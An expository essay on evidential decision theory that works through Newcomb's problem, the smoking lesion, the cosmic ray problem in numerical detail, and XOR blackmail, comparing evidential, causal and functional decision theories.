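# Self-fulfilling prophecies in evidential decision theory: the cosmic ray problem and the cost of acting on correlations

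## How evidential decision theory uses correlations

Evidential decision theory is the theory that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. Less formally, she does whatever she would be happiest to learn she had done. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Philosophers have argued about it since, mostly because it counts every correlation between an act and the rest of the world, including those with things the act cannot influence. As a result, an agent's beliefs about what she will do can determine what she does. In the cosmic ray problem, for example, an agent takes $1 instead of $100 because she is nearly sure she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disturbed her brain.

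### News value

The rule needs probabilities, and it needs utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. For an act *a*:

V(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) · U(outcome)

The agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability given the act *a*, and adds up the products. The sum is written V(*a*), a notation that comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes V(*a*) as news value, meaning how welcome it would be to hear that one had done *a*.

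The vertical bar means "given". The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, provided the probability of A is above zero. Suppose 50 of 100 students study for an exam. Of those, 45 pass, as do 10 of the other 50. A student picked at random passes with probability 0.55. This probability is 45/50, or 0.9, given that she studied, and 10/50, or 0.2, given that she did not. Conditioning on an act means considering only the cases in which the agent does it.

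The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies those two conditional probabilities to a student who would rather not study. She reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she passes or fails, so she shouldn't study. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. Studying then has a news value of 1 · 0.9 − 8 · 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has a news value of 5 · 0.2 − 2 · 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. Her argument went wrong because it ignored that she is much more likely to pass if she studies. In this case the act brings about the outcome it is evidence for, and nobody in the debate disputes the answer.

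### Conditioning and intervening

The disputes concern non-causal correlations, in which an act is evidence of some state of the world but does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads on the next toss too, but the first toss does not affect the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate the point in *Functional Decision Theory* with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that someone took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

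Suppose 1,000 people face the two bills. Ten have such a buyer nearby, know it, and take the $1. Of the other 990, two take the $1 by mistake. Ten of the twelve people who take the $1 have a buyer, so the twelve end up with about $834 on average. If an experimenter instead picked people at random from the whole thousand and gave them the $1, only one in a hundred would have a buyer nearby, and the average would fall to about $11, far below the $100 they could have had.

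What the experimenter does is an intervention: she sets a variable by hand, which cuts its links to its own causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(*a*). Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two operations side by side. Let *s* be a hidden state that may influence both the act and the outcome, and sum over its possible values:

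Conditioning: P(outcome | a) = Σ P(outcome | s, a) · P(s | a)

Intervening: P(outcome | do(a)) = Σ P(outcome | s, a) · P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditioning on an act changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, while intervening leaves them unchanged. An evidential agent, meaning one that follows evidential decision theory, conditions on its acts.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory uses her own probabilities, given everything she knows. If she has looked around and seen no buyer, the thought of taking the $1 will not persuade her that one is there, so the two bills are not yet an objection to the theory. Critics need a case in which her act is still evidence given everything else she knows.

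### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the most famous such case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if he or she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

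| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through the sum, treating dollars as utility:

V(one box) = 0.99 · $1,000,000 + 0.01 · $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print $999,000 for the first figure by mistake; elsewhere in the same paper they give $990,000.) With these prizes, taking one box has the higher news value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Because the predictor needs so little accuracy, Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with the same structure are fairly common, such as when employers guess how trustworthy their staff are.

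The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. In each column of the table, taking both boxes (the lower row) yields $1,000 more.

### The smoking lesion

Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem reject the same calculation when it concerns their health. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

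In the simplest model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Refraining then has a news value of 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking has a news value of 0.01 · $1,001,000 + 0.99 · $1,000 = $11,000. These are the same values as in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with observing that renaming the variables turns either problem into the other. The evidential agent therefore refrains, giving up a harmless pleasure without changing her chance of cancer.

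The smoking example confuses some readers because smoking does cause cancer, so other writers have devised cleaner ones. Everitt and colleagues use a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, so that stroking a kitten is evidence of infection. *Egan and Agents* quotes a case of Price's in which doctors discover that eating chocolate does not cause migraine, because a pre-migrainous state causes both the craving and the later headache. A chocolate lover with migraines should welcome the discovery, since she has nothing to gain by abstaining, but if she goes by news value she will abstain anyway.

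It is uncertain how much these medical cases prove. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that the agent can feel her own craving, and that once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more from the act (the "tickle defence"). Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory but also call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused". They argue that if evidential agents all refrain, smoking is not correlated with the lesion among them, so the agent in the story is relying on statistics that are false of people like her. They recommend that philosophers replace the problem with others, including the cosmic ray problem.

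### What the formula leaves out

An evidential agent calculates expected utility from only a probability distribution and a utility function, so she cannot correct her verdict on smoking by noting that the correlation is not causal. Suppose she is unsure whether smoking causes cancer or merely accompanies it. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out, the question should make no difference to her. Her choice depends on the probability of cancer given that she smokes, so if that probability is the same on both hypotheses, her choice is too. Causal knowledge can affect her choice only by changing the conditional probabilities.

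Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act that would cause the best results in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Gibbard and Harper evaluate an act by asking what would happen if one performed it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent's model contains her probabilities and a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and she evaluates an act by intervening on it in the graph. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from her act to the contents of the opaque box, so she gives a full box the same probability *p* whichever act she considers. One box is worth $1,000,000 · *p* to her, and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. She smokes for the same reason. Causal decision theorists write their formula in several ways, some with conditionals of the form "if I did this, that would happen" and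 some with lists of the facts outside the agent's influence, but the versions agree on cases like these.

Under functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. It would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336. A functional agent who imagines taking both boxes therefore imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. She compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. But a lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so imagining that she smokes doesn't change her estimate of her chance of cancer, and she smokes. Applying the theory requires a graph of everything that depends on the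 output of a piece of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to work out such a graph from observation, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in studying the theory.

### Why people accept it, and Lewis's charge

According to Price, Jeffrey originally wanted to extend the statistician Leonard Savage's earlier theory to situations in which the outcome may depend on what the agent chooses. He did so without using the notion of cause, and for many people that is still the theory's attraction, because probability theory defines exactly when one thing is evidence of another, while philosophers have never agreed on what causation is. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, grants that Jeffrey's theory is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" before he rejects it. Jeffrey's account of desirability also makes an act's news value equal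 to how desirable the act is, all things considered. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes, opponents must then hold that a rational agent sometimes picks an act she finds less desirable than another available to her.

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem also seems better if the aim is to get rich, because people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. In their view, the predictor gave one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Price quotes Lewis as calling the dispute a "standoff", since each side can go on thinking that the other's best point proves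 nothing. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favored taking two boxes, 21.3% favored taking one, and almost half chose neither answer.

Lewis objected that in Newcomb's problem and its relatives, evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent arranges to receive good news about matters she cannot control. The objection is still known by that phrase. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains that a causal agent tries to improve the world she finds herself in, whereas an evidential agent tries to give herself good news about it, even if doing so makes the world worse.

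An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows how high that price can go. The predictor is a demon who is right 95% of the time and who threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If she refuses, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because once she knows the contents, her choice is evidence only about whether she gets the extra £1,000. Refusing is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and its news value is about £51,000. Paying and then taking one box has a news value of £950,000 minus the fee, or £850,000. So she pays the £100,000, even though paying cannot change what is in the box.

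### Beliefs about one's own act

The formula uses the probabilities of the agent's own acts, because P(outcome | *a*) has P(*a*) in its denominator. This usually doesn't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem. Whether she starts out 10% or 90% confident that she will take one box, the probability that the box is full given that she does so is 0.99, so she takes one box. But if she is certain that she will take both boxes, taking one has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined and she can't include that option in the comparison. She then takes both, as she expected. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this point to Spohn, and add that beliefs this extreme can make an evidential agent do anything at all, whatever else she knows. A causal agent avoids this problem because her comparison never uses the probability that she will do the act.

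A belief of this kind is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because an agent who uses it in her decision rule is led to do the act it predicts. In an ordinary self-fulfilling prophecy, the belief comes true through its effects on the world, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Here, the belief comes true through its effect on the agent's own calculation. An evidential agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill takes the $1, because she has no way to evaluate the alternative. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "EDT agents condition, they don't counterfact". A defender of evidential decision theory can fairly reply that no sensible agent is completely certain of her next act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the cosmic ray problem, in which the agent has a small doubt about what she will do and still takes the $1.

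## The cosmic ray problem, step by step

### Certainty

An evidential agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill has no way to evaluate taking the $100 bill beside it. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that, in their version of evidential decision theory, an agent does not consider acts to which she gives probability zero. Taking the $1 is then her only option, so she takes it. She would do the same if the alternative were $1,000,000, because she never compares the amounts.

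The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whom they credit with the point, made a more general complaint. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, compares several mathematical models of choice and objects to Jeffrey's because it treats acts like any other events and so gives them probabilities. He thinks these probabilities should play no part in a decision, since a person chooses the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". In the case of the two bills, however, the choice depends entirely on the probability of an act.

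In Spohn's statement of Jeffrey's model, the rule for averaging over outcomes covers only events with nonzero probability, so it leaves the value of a zero-probability act open. Someone who follows Jeffrey could therefore reject the convention and keep the rest of the theory.

The usual defence is that nobody is completely certain of her next act, and even a small doubt is enough. A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, might strike the agent's brain at the wrong moment and make her take the $100. The probability of taking the $100 is therefore above zero, so she can calculate its news value.

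This defence works better for people than for computer programs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted an exact definition of a good decision, which designers of AI systems could try to approximate. They considered a deterministic program in a deterministic world. Such a program takes exactly one of the acts open to it, and a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives all the others probability zero. The program's certainty about its own act therefore comes from being well informed. A designer could make the program uncertain about what it will do, but Soares and Fallenstein regard this as only a partial and unsatisfactory remedy.

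### From a sketch to a dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein then argue that adding chance to the world doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two acts, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the better act, the rays have compromised it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. Once the agent subtracts that sum from the value of the better act, it can rate the worse act higher.

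Their example is a few sentences long and has no figures. They use it to make a complaint that doesn't depend on division by zero. Even when the conditional probabilities exist, they say, these may contain "spurious correlations" with what could cause the agent to act that way. The correlation is real, but by "spurious" they mean that it has no bearing on what the act would achieve.

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares turned the sketch into a dilemma they named the cosmic ray problem, replacing the program with a person and the reset with a hospital visit. An agent must take either $1 or $100. With a vanishingly small probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must go to the hospital for a check-up that costs $1,000.

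Suppose that, according to her own picture of the world, she almost always takes the $1. Then when she does take the $100, it is because a ray has struck her. Taking the $100 means paying for the check-up, which leaves her $900 out of pocket, so she takes the $1. (Causal and functional agents take the $100 whatever they expect of themselves.)

The argument involves two small probabilities, the chance of a ray and the chance that the agent takes the $100 without one. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a number for either, but the result depends on the relative size of the two. If she is only fairly confident that she will take the $1, the argument fails.

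### The probability of a ray, given the $100

Let *q* be the agent's starting belief, meaning her probability, before choosing, that her undisturbed choice will be the $100. Let *ε* be the ray probability. Assume that a ray is equally likely whichever bill she has settled on, that it reverses her choice, and that she always finds out. (Other readings of "the opposite of what she would otherwise have done" are possible, and some of the proposed repairs depend on them.) There are four cases:

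| Undisturbed choice | Ray | Probability | Bill she takes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | no | q(1−ε) | $100 | $100 |
| $100 | yes | qε | $1 | −$999 |
| $1 | no | (1−q)(1−ε) | $1 | $1 |
| $1 | yes | (1−q)ε | $100 | −$900 |

She ends up with the $100 in the first case and the last. The probability that a ray has struck her, given that she takes the $100, is the last case's share of those two:

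P(ray | takes $100) = ε(1−q) / [ε(1−q) + (1−ε)q]

The two middle cases give the corresponding figure for the $1:

P(ray | takes $1) = εq / [εq + (1−ε)(1−q)]

Each bill's news value is its face value minus the expected cost of the check-up:

V($100) = $100 − $1,000 · P(ray | takes $100)

V($1) = $1 − $1,000 · P(ray | takes $1)

As *q* goes to 0, the first conditional probability goes to 1 and the second goes to 0, so the value of taking the $100 goes to −$900 and the value of taking the $1 goes to $1. These values also hold when *q* is exactly 0, because the ray alone gives taking the $100 a probability of *ε*. So even if the agent is certain of her undisturbed choice, she can evaluate both options without a convention about acts of probability zero, and she still takes the $1.

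At *q* = 1/2 both conditional probabilities equal *ε*, so the expected cost of the check-up is the same for either bill. She takes the $100 because it is worth $99 more.

The check-up can affect her comparison of the two bills even though a ray is equally likely whichever one she has settled on. Her formula conditions on the bill she takes, which already reflects any effect of the ray. Suppose she is nearly sure that she will settle on the $1. If she ends up with the $100, either she settled on it after all or a ray reversed her choice. Both explanations are improbable, but the less likely she thinks she was to settle on the $100, the more she should suspect a ray.

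With a ray probability of one in a million, the figures are as follows:

| Starting belief q | P(ray given $100) | V($100) | V($1) | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 | $1 |
| 9.1 in a million | about 0.099 | about $1 | $1 | either (tipping point) |
| 100 in a million | about 0.0099 | about $90 | $1 | $100 |
| 1/2 | 0.000001 | about $100 | about $1 | $100 |
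| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 | $100 |

### The tipping point

The third row of that table marks where her choice changes. The $100 bill is worth $99 more than the $1 bill, so she is indifferent when taking it adds $99 to the expected cost of the check-up. The check-up costs $1,000, so the probability of a ray has to be 0.099 higher given the $100 than given the $1. When *ε* and *q* are both tiny, the probability of a ray given the $1 is negligible: at the tipping point in the table it is about nine in a trillion. That leaves:

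P(ray | takes $100) ≈ 0.099

It is easier to solve this for *q* with odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. The odds against a ray, given the $100, are 0.901 to 0.099, or about 9.1 to 1. They are also the ratio of the two ways in which she can end up with the $100, namely (1−ε)q to ε(1−q). Setting these equal gives:

q / (1−q) ≈ 9.1 · ε / (1−ε)

For small probabilities this is *q* ≈ 9.1*ε*, so the agent takes the $1 only if her starting belief is below about nine times the ray probability.

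Counting agents confirms the result. Suppose there are a billion agents, with a ray probability of one in a million and a starting belief of 9.1 in a million that correctly describes the group. About 9,100 of them take the $100 undisturbed. Rays strike 1,000 agents, nearly all of whom had settled on the $1, so about 1,000 more take the $100. Of the roughly 10,100 people who take the $100, 9.9% need a check-up. The average cost across all of them is $99, which cancels the $99 they gain by taking the larger bill.

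So a one-in-ten probability of a ray, conditional on taking the $100, is enough for the agent to refuse it. But because the ray is so rare, the probability gets that high only if she is almost certain that she would not take the $100 undisturbed. An agent who gives herself even one chance in a thousand of taking it undisturbed will take it.

A more common disturbance requires a less extreme belief. If the ray is replaced by a lapse of attention that reverses one choice in a hundred, and the penalty stays at $1,000, the agent takes the $1 whenever *q* is below about 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares made the ray vanishingly rare because they were answering the claim that a tiny doubt would keep the agent from this mistake. But rarity makes the mistake harder to make, because the rarer the ray is, the lower *q* must be for her to take the $1.

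### How large a sum she can give up

The $99 and the $1,000 play different roles. Let *D* be the sum she gives up by taking the worse option and *C* the penalty that follows a ray. She takes the worse option when the better one raises the expected penalty by more than *D*:

C · [P(ray | better option) − P(ray | worse option)] > D

For small *ε* and *q* we can again ignore the second probability. The condition becomes:

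q / (1−q) < [ε / (1−ε)] · (C−D) / D, approximately

With *C* = $1,000 and *D* = $99, the last factor is 901/99, the 9.1 found above. The difference between the two probabilities in the exact condition cannot exceed 1, so taking the better option adds at most *C* to the expected penalty. She will therefore never give up *C* or more, but she can give up any smaller sum if her starting belief is extreme enough.

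With the $1,000 penalty and the one-in-a-million ray, the belief she needs for each sacrifice is:

| Sum given up, D | She gives it up if q is below about |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $99 | 9.1 in a million |
| $500 | 1 in a million |
| $900 | 1 in 9 million |
| $999 | 1 in a billion |

A large penalty is essential. If the check-up cost $50, she would take the $100 even at *q* = 0, since $100 minus $50 is still more than $1. In the case of complete certainty, she left the $100 even though there was no penalty, because she could not evaluate taking it. In the cosmic ray problem, she can evaluate taking it, and she rejects it because it would be evidence that she faces the penalty.

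Large sums offer no protection by themselves, since the condition depends only on the ratio of *D* to *C*. Multiply every figure in the original problem by 10,000, so that the agent chooses between $10,000 and $1,000,000 and a check-up costs $10,000,000. The tipping point is still 9.1 times the ray probability. (These sums treat dollars as utility. For someone to whom the tenth million matters less than the first, *D* and *C* should be in units of utility, and the ratio would change.)

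For a case without cosmic rays, suppose a woman has inherited $1,000,000 and must sign one of two forms, either accepting the money or renouncing it. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a small stroke will make her sign the form she decided against, and she would then need care costing $5,000,000. She is practically certain that she will renounce the money if her brain works normally.

If she follows evidential decision theory, she reasons that signing the acceptance would almost certainly mean she has had a stroke, even though neither form affects whether she has one. At *q* = 0, accepting has a news value of $1,000,000 − $5,000,000 = −$4,000,000, compared with zero for renouncing, so she renounces the inheritance. Because (*C*−*D*)/*D* is 4, she renounces whenever she puts her probability of accepting without a stroke below about four in a million.

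This version is harder to believe than the original because few people are practically certain that they would turn down a million dollars. The problem takes that belief as given, so it matters whether an agent could hold it consistently and how she might have come to hold it.

### Two beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose that one agent in the original problem is sure she will take the $1 unless a ray strikes her, and another, with the same values and the same ray probability, is sure she will take the $100 unless a ray strikes her. The first takes the $1, as already shown. By the same reasoning, the second takes the $100, because if she took the $1, it could only be because a ray had struck her, and she would end up with $1 − $1,000 = −$999.

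Both agents follow the same rule without error and correctly predict what they will do. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, the first can expect about $1 and the second about $100. Neither has a reason to switch, because by her own calculation the first is $901 better off taking the $1, and the second is $1,099 better off taking the $100.

Intermediate beliefs are less stable. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the evidential formula doesn't specify how an agent should arrive at consistent starting beliefs. They note that this may be difficult if she has beliefs about her own acts, because she then has to assign probabilities to what her own rule will recommend. In the cosmic ray problem, we can work out which beliefs are consistent. If she follows the rule, her undisturbed choice is certain to be the $100 whenever *q* is above the tipping point and the $1 whenever *q* is below it.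 So a starting belief of 1/2 cannot be right about an agent who always follows the rule. Only 0 and 1 can be, with one possible exception. At the tipping point she is indifferent, so that belief could be right only if she happened to break ties at exactly that rate.

An agent who notices this will revise her belief. If she begins at 1/2, she sees that she will take the $100, raises *q* to 1, and finds that the $100 still looks better. If she begins at five in a million, she sees that she will take the $1, lowers *q* to 0, and finds the $1 even more attractive. Thinking more about what she will do therefore makes a bad starting belief worse. She also cannot work out the correct value of *q* from her rule alone, because the rule's recommendation depends on *q*, and both 0 and 1 are consistent with the rule.

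The belief that leads to the $100 is much easier to reach than the one that leads to the $1. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an agent ends up taking the $1 only if she starts out giving herself less than a nine-in-a-million chance of taking the $100. An agent who starts with any ordinary uncertainty about herself takes the $100, and further reflection doesn't change her choice. The problem therefore shows that an evidential agent who expects to pass up the $100 can be entirely consistent, and that nothing in her decision rule corrects this expectation. It doesn't show that evidential agents usually pass up the $100.

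Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate the bad belief without explaining where it came from. It could come from a long record. Suppose the agent starts out treating every rate of taking the $100, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, then looks back on *n* undisturbed choices in which she always took the $1. By Laplace's rule of succession, her probability that she will take the $100 in the next undisturbed choice is 1/(*n*+2). That falls below 9.1 in a million only after about 110,000 choices, but with the one-in-a-hundred lapse of attention, 11 choices are enough.

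The rule can't have produced such a record while *q* was still high, so the record would need another explanation. Perhaps for years she had a good reason to prefer the $1, such as a buyer who paid more for small bills. If she treats her old choices as a guide to her next one, she may go on taking the $1 after that reason is gone.

Testimony could have the same effect more quickly. Suppose someone she trusts completely tells her that she only ever takes the $100 when a ray has struck her. She then takes the $1, which makes the claim true. If she had instead been told that she only ever takes the $1 when a ray has struck her, she would have taken the $100 and made that claim true.

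### Why better statistics would not correct her

An agent who gives up $99 for fear of a one-in-a-million event does not overestimate the danger, though she may seem to. Before she acts, she assigns probability *ε* to a ray strike, whatever she believes about her own choice, so by her own estimate the check-up will cost her a tenth of a cent on average. Only her probability of a strike given that she takes the $100 is high, and that probability is accurate.

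In another group of a billion agents, all are sure that their undisturbed choice will be the $1. Rays strike about 1,000 of them, who take the $100, pay for the check-up, and end up $900 worse off. The rest take the $1. A statistician who surveyed the whole group would find that every agent who took the $100 had needed a check-up and that none who took the $1 had. She would arrive at the same conditional probabilities as the agents, and a larger survey would only make her more confident. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's fears as "(therefore) correct".

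An agent could also take the $1 because of an ordinary mistake, such as believing that the $100 bill is a forgery and that she would have to pay a $1,000 fine for spending it. She too would end up $99 poorer than she could have been, but her belief is false whichever bill she takes, and a bank clerk could correct it by examining the bill. The same decision rule would then lead her to take the $100. The agent in the cosmic ray problem already has the correct information. Inspecting the bills or studying past choices would not change her mind, because the only evidence against her view would be an undisturbed choice of the $100, and she never makes one.

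For the same reason, the problem avoids Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about the smoking lesion, that the correlation would disappear among evidential agents. Here the correlation holds among evidential agents with her starting belief because they act on the correlation. If they stopped, many people would take the $100 without being hit by a ray, and taking it would no longer be evidence of a ray.

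The loss comes from the first of the four cases in the table, in which she chooses the $100, no ray strikes, and she keeps all of it. News value weights each case by its probability, and at *q* = 0 this case has probability zero. So when she works out what taking the $100 is worth, she averages only over cases in which a ray has struck her.

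## The critics' case: a conditional probability is the wrong guide to action

Causal and functional decision theorists accept the probabilities of the agent who leaves the $100 behind, but say she has used them to answer the wrong question. She needs to know what she would get if she decided to take the $100, and she would almost certainly get $100.

These critics disagree about Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that this disagreement makes the problem a poor test of Lewis's charge that evidential agents manage the news. Functional agents also take one box, but not because doing so would be good news. The charge is more convincing in cases where both rivals reject the evidential agent's choice. The cosmic ray problem is one such case, and although it requires a strange belief about oneself, critics have also found cases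 that don't require one.

### Correlations without a mechanism

In all three theories, the agent imagines, for each act, a world in which she does it, works out that world's expected utility, and picks the act with the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who observed that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects and differ only over the point of view from which to assess an act. The dispute is therefore about how to build the imagined world, particularly which other facts should change along with the act.

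An evidential agent imagines the outcome of an act by conditioning on it. She keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, "even where there is no mechanism underlying the persistence", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it. Cosmic rays can make people pick up $100 bills, but picking up a $100 bill does not attract cosmic rays. She ignores this difference, so when she imagines taking the $100, she also imagines a ray.

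When choosing an act, a causal agent considers only the correlations that the act brings about. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) states the rule that agents should choose acts that promote good outcomes, even when those acts indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause. A functional agent also considers correlations that run through her decision procedure, such as the one between her choice and an accurate prediction of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that evidential agents consider too many correlations and causal agents too few.

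If an evidential agent believes a warning that it only ever takes the $100 when a ray has struck it, it turns down the $100 and so makes the warning true, whereas a causal or functional agent takes the $100 anyway and makes the warning false.

She can do this because the correlation depended on what people like her were choosing. Suppose a billion agents are all sure of settling on the $1, until someone persuades them to settle on the $100 instead. Rays still strike about 1,000 of them, who take the $1, pay for the check-up and lose $999 each. Everyone else keeps $100, and the average is a fraction of a cent below $100. A survey taken beforehand would have been accurate, but useless for predicting what they could gain by choosing differently, which is what an agent needs to know when choosing.

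### What the rivals calculate

In the graph version of causal decision theory, the agent evaluates a bill by setting her act by hand. Arrows run into the act from her undisturbed choice and from the ray. Setting the act cuts both, so the probability of a ray stays at *ε* whichever bill she imagines taking:

Value of taking the $100 = $100 − $1,000*ε*

Value of taking the $1 = $1 − $1,000*ε*

The expected cost of the check-up is the same on both lines, so the $100 is better by exactly $99.

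There is something odd about the worlds she imagines here. In some of them she had settled on the $100, a ray has struck, and she is holding the $100 all the same, although the ray should have made her take the $1. This happens because the intervention cuts the arrow from the ray to the act. It adds nothing to either side of the comparison, but a functional agent avoids it altogether. She sets the output of her decision procedure and lets the ray do its work afterwards. If the output is the $100, she keeps $100 with probability 1 − *ε*, and with probability *ε* the ray reverses her choice and she loses $999. If the output is the $1, she keeps $1 with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise loses $900:

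Value of settling on the $100 = $100(1 − *ε*) − $999*ε* = $100 − $1,099*ε*

Value of settling on the $1 = $1(1 − *ε*) − $900*ε* = $1 − $901*ε*

The difference is $99 − $198*ε*, so she settles on the $100 whenever *ε* is below 1/2. If rays reversed more than half of all choices, the best way to end up with the $100 would be to settle on the $1. (A causal theorist who counts settling on a bill as the act gets the same two figures, since nobody in the story predicts anything.)

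The starting belief *q* appears in none of these formulas. To compare them with news value, it helps to go back to the lapse of attention that reverses one choice in a hundred:

| Method | Starting belief q | $100 bill | $1 bill | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0 | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| Conditioning on the act | 1/2 | $90 | −$9 | $100 |
| Conditioning on the act | 1 | $100 | −$999 | $100 |
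| Intervening on the act | any | $90 | −$9 | $100 |
| Intervening on the decision | any | $89.01 | −$8.01 | $100 |

At *q* = 1/2, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give identical figures, because the bill she takes is no evidence about whether she has had a lapse. As *q* moves away from 1/2 in either direction, the evidential figures increasingly differ from the causal ones. When *q* is close to 1, the difference is harmless because it only makes the better bill look even better.

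The rival theories also determine what the agent should believe about herself. An evidential agent can consistently expect to take either bill, but a causal agent's rule recommends the $100 whatever she expects. If she knows this, she can consistently believe only that she will take the $100 when undisturbed. She could start out sure that she would take the $1, but she would be wrong, and working through her own rule would show her the mistake.

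### A letter about termites

A defender of evidential decision theory can reply that hardly anyone is nearly certain they would leave $100 on the table. Critics therefore put more weight on a case called XOR blackmail, which works for almost any beliefs the agent has about herself. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) Yudkowsky and Soares's version involves a house.

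The agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, but she doesn't know whether it is true. A predictor who is greedy, accurate and known for honesty finds out and drafts a letter. The letter says that the predictor sent it only because either the rumor is false and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving it, or the rumor is true and she will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which the predictor sent only after predicting her response and confirming that the condition held.

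An evidential agent pays because paying has a much higher news value than refusing. Given that she has the letter and pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. Given that she has the letter and refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

In a note on the *termite dilemma* page of LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, Yudkowsky objects to calling the problem blackmail, because this is not what people normally mean by the word. The predictor did not bring the termites, cannot remove them, and makes no threat. The agent is paying only for evidence about the state of her house.

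The damage is easier to see if we include the cases in which no letter comes:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Someone who would refuse to pay loses $1,000,000*t* on average, and someone who would pay loses $1,000(1 − *t*) more. If *t* is 1%, the refuser loses $10,000 on average and the payer loses $10,990.

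Suppose one house on a street of 100 is infested. If all the residents were people who would pay, the predictor would write to the 99 whose houses are not infested and collect $99,000. If they were all people who would refuse, the predictor would write only to the owner of the infested house and collect nothing. The same number of houses would be infested in both cases.

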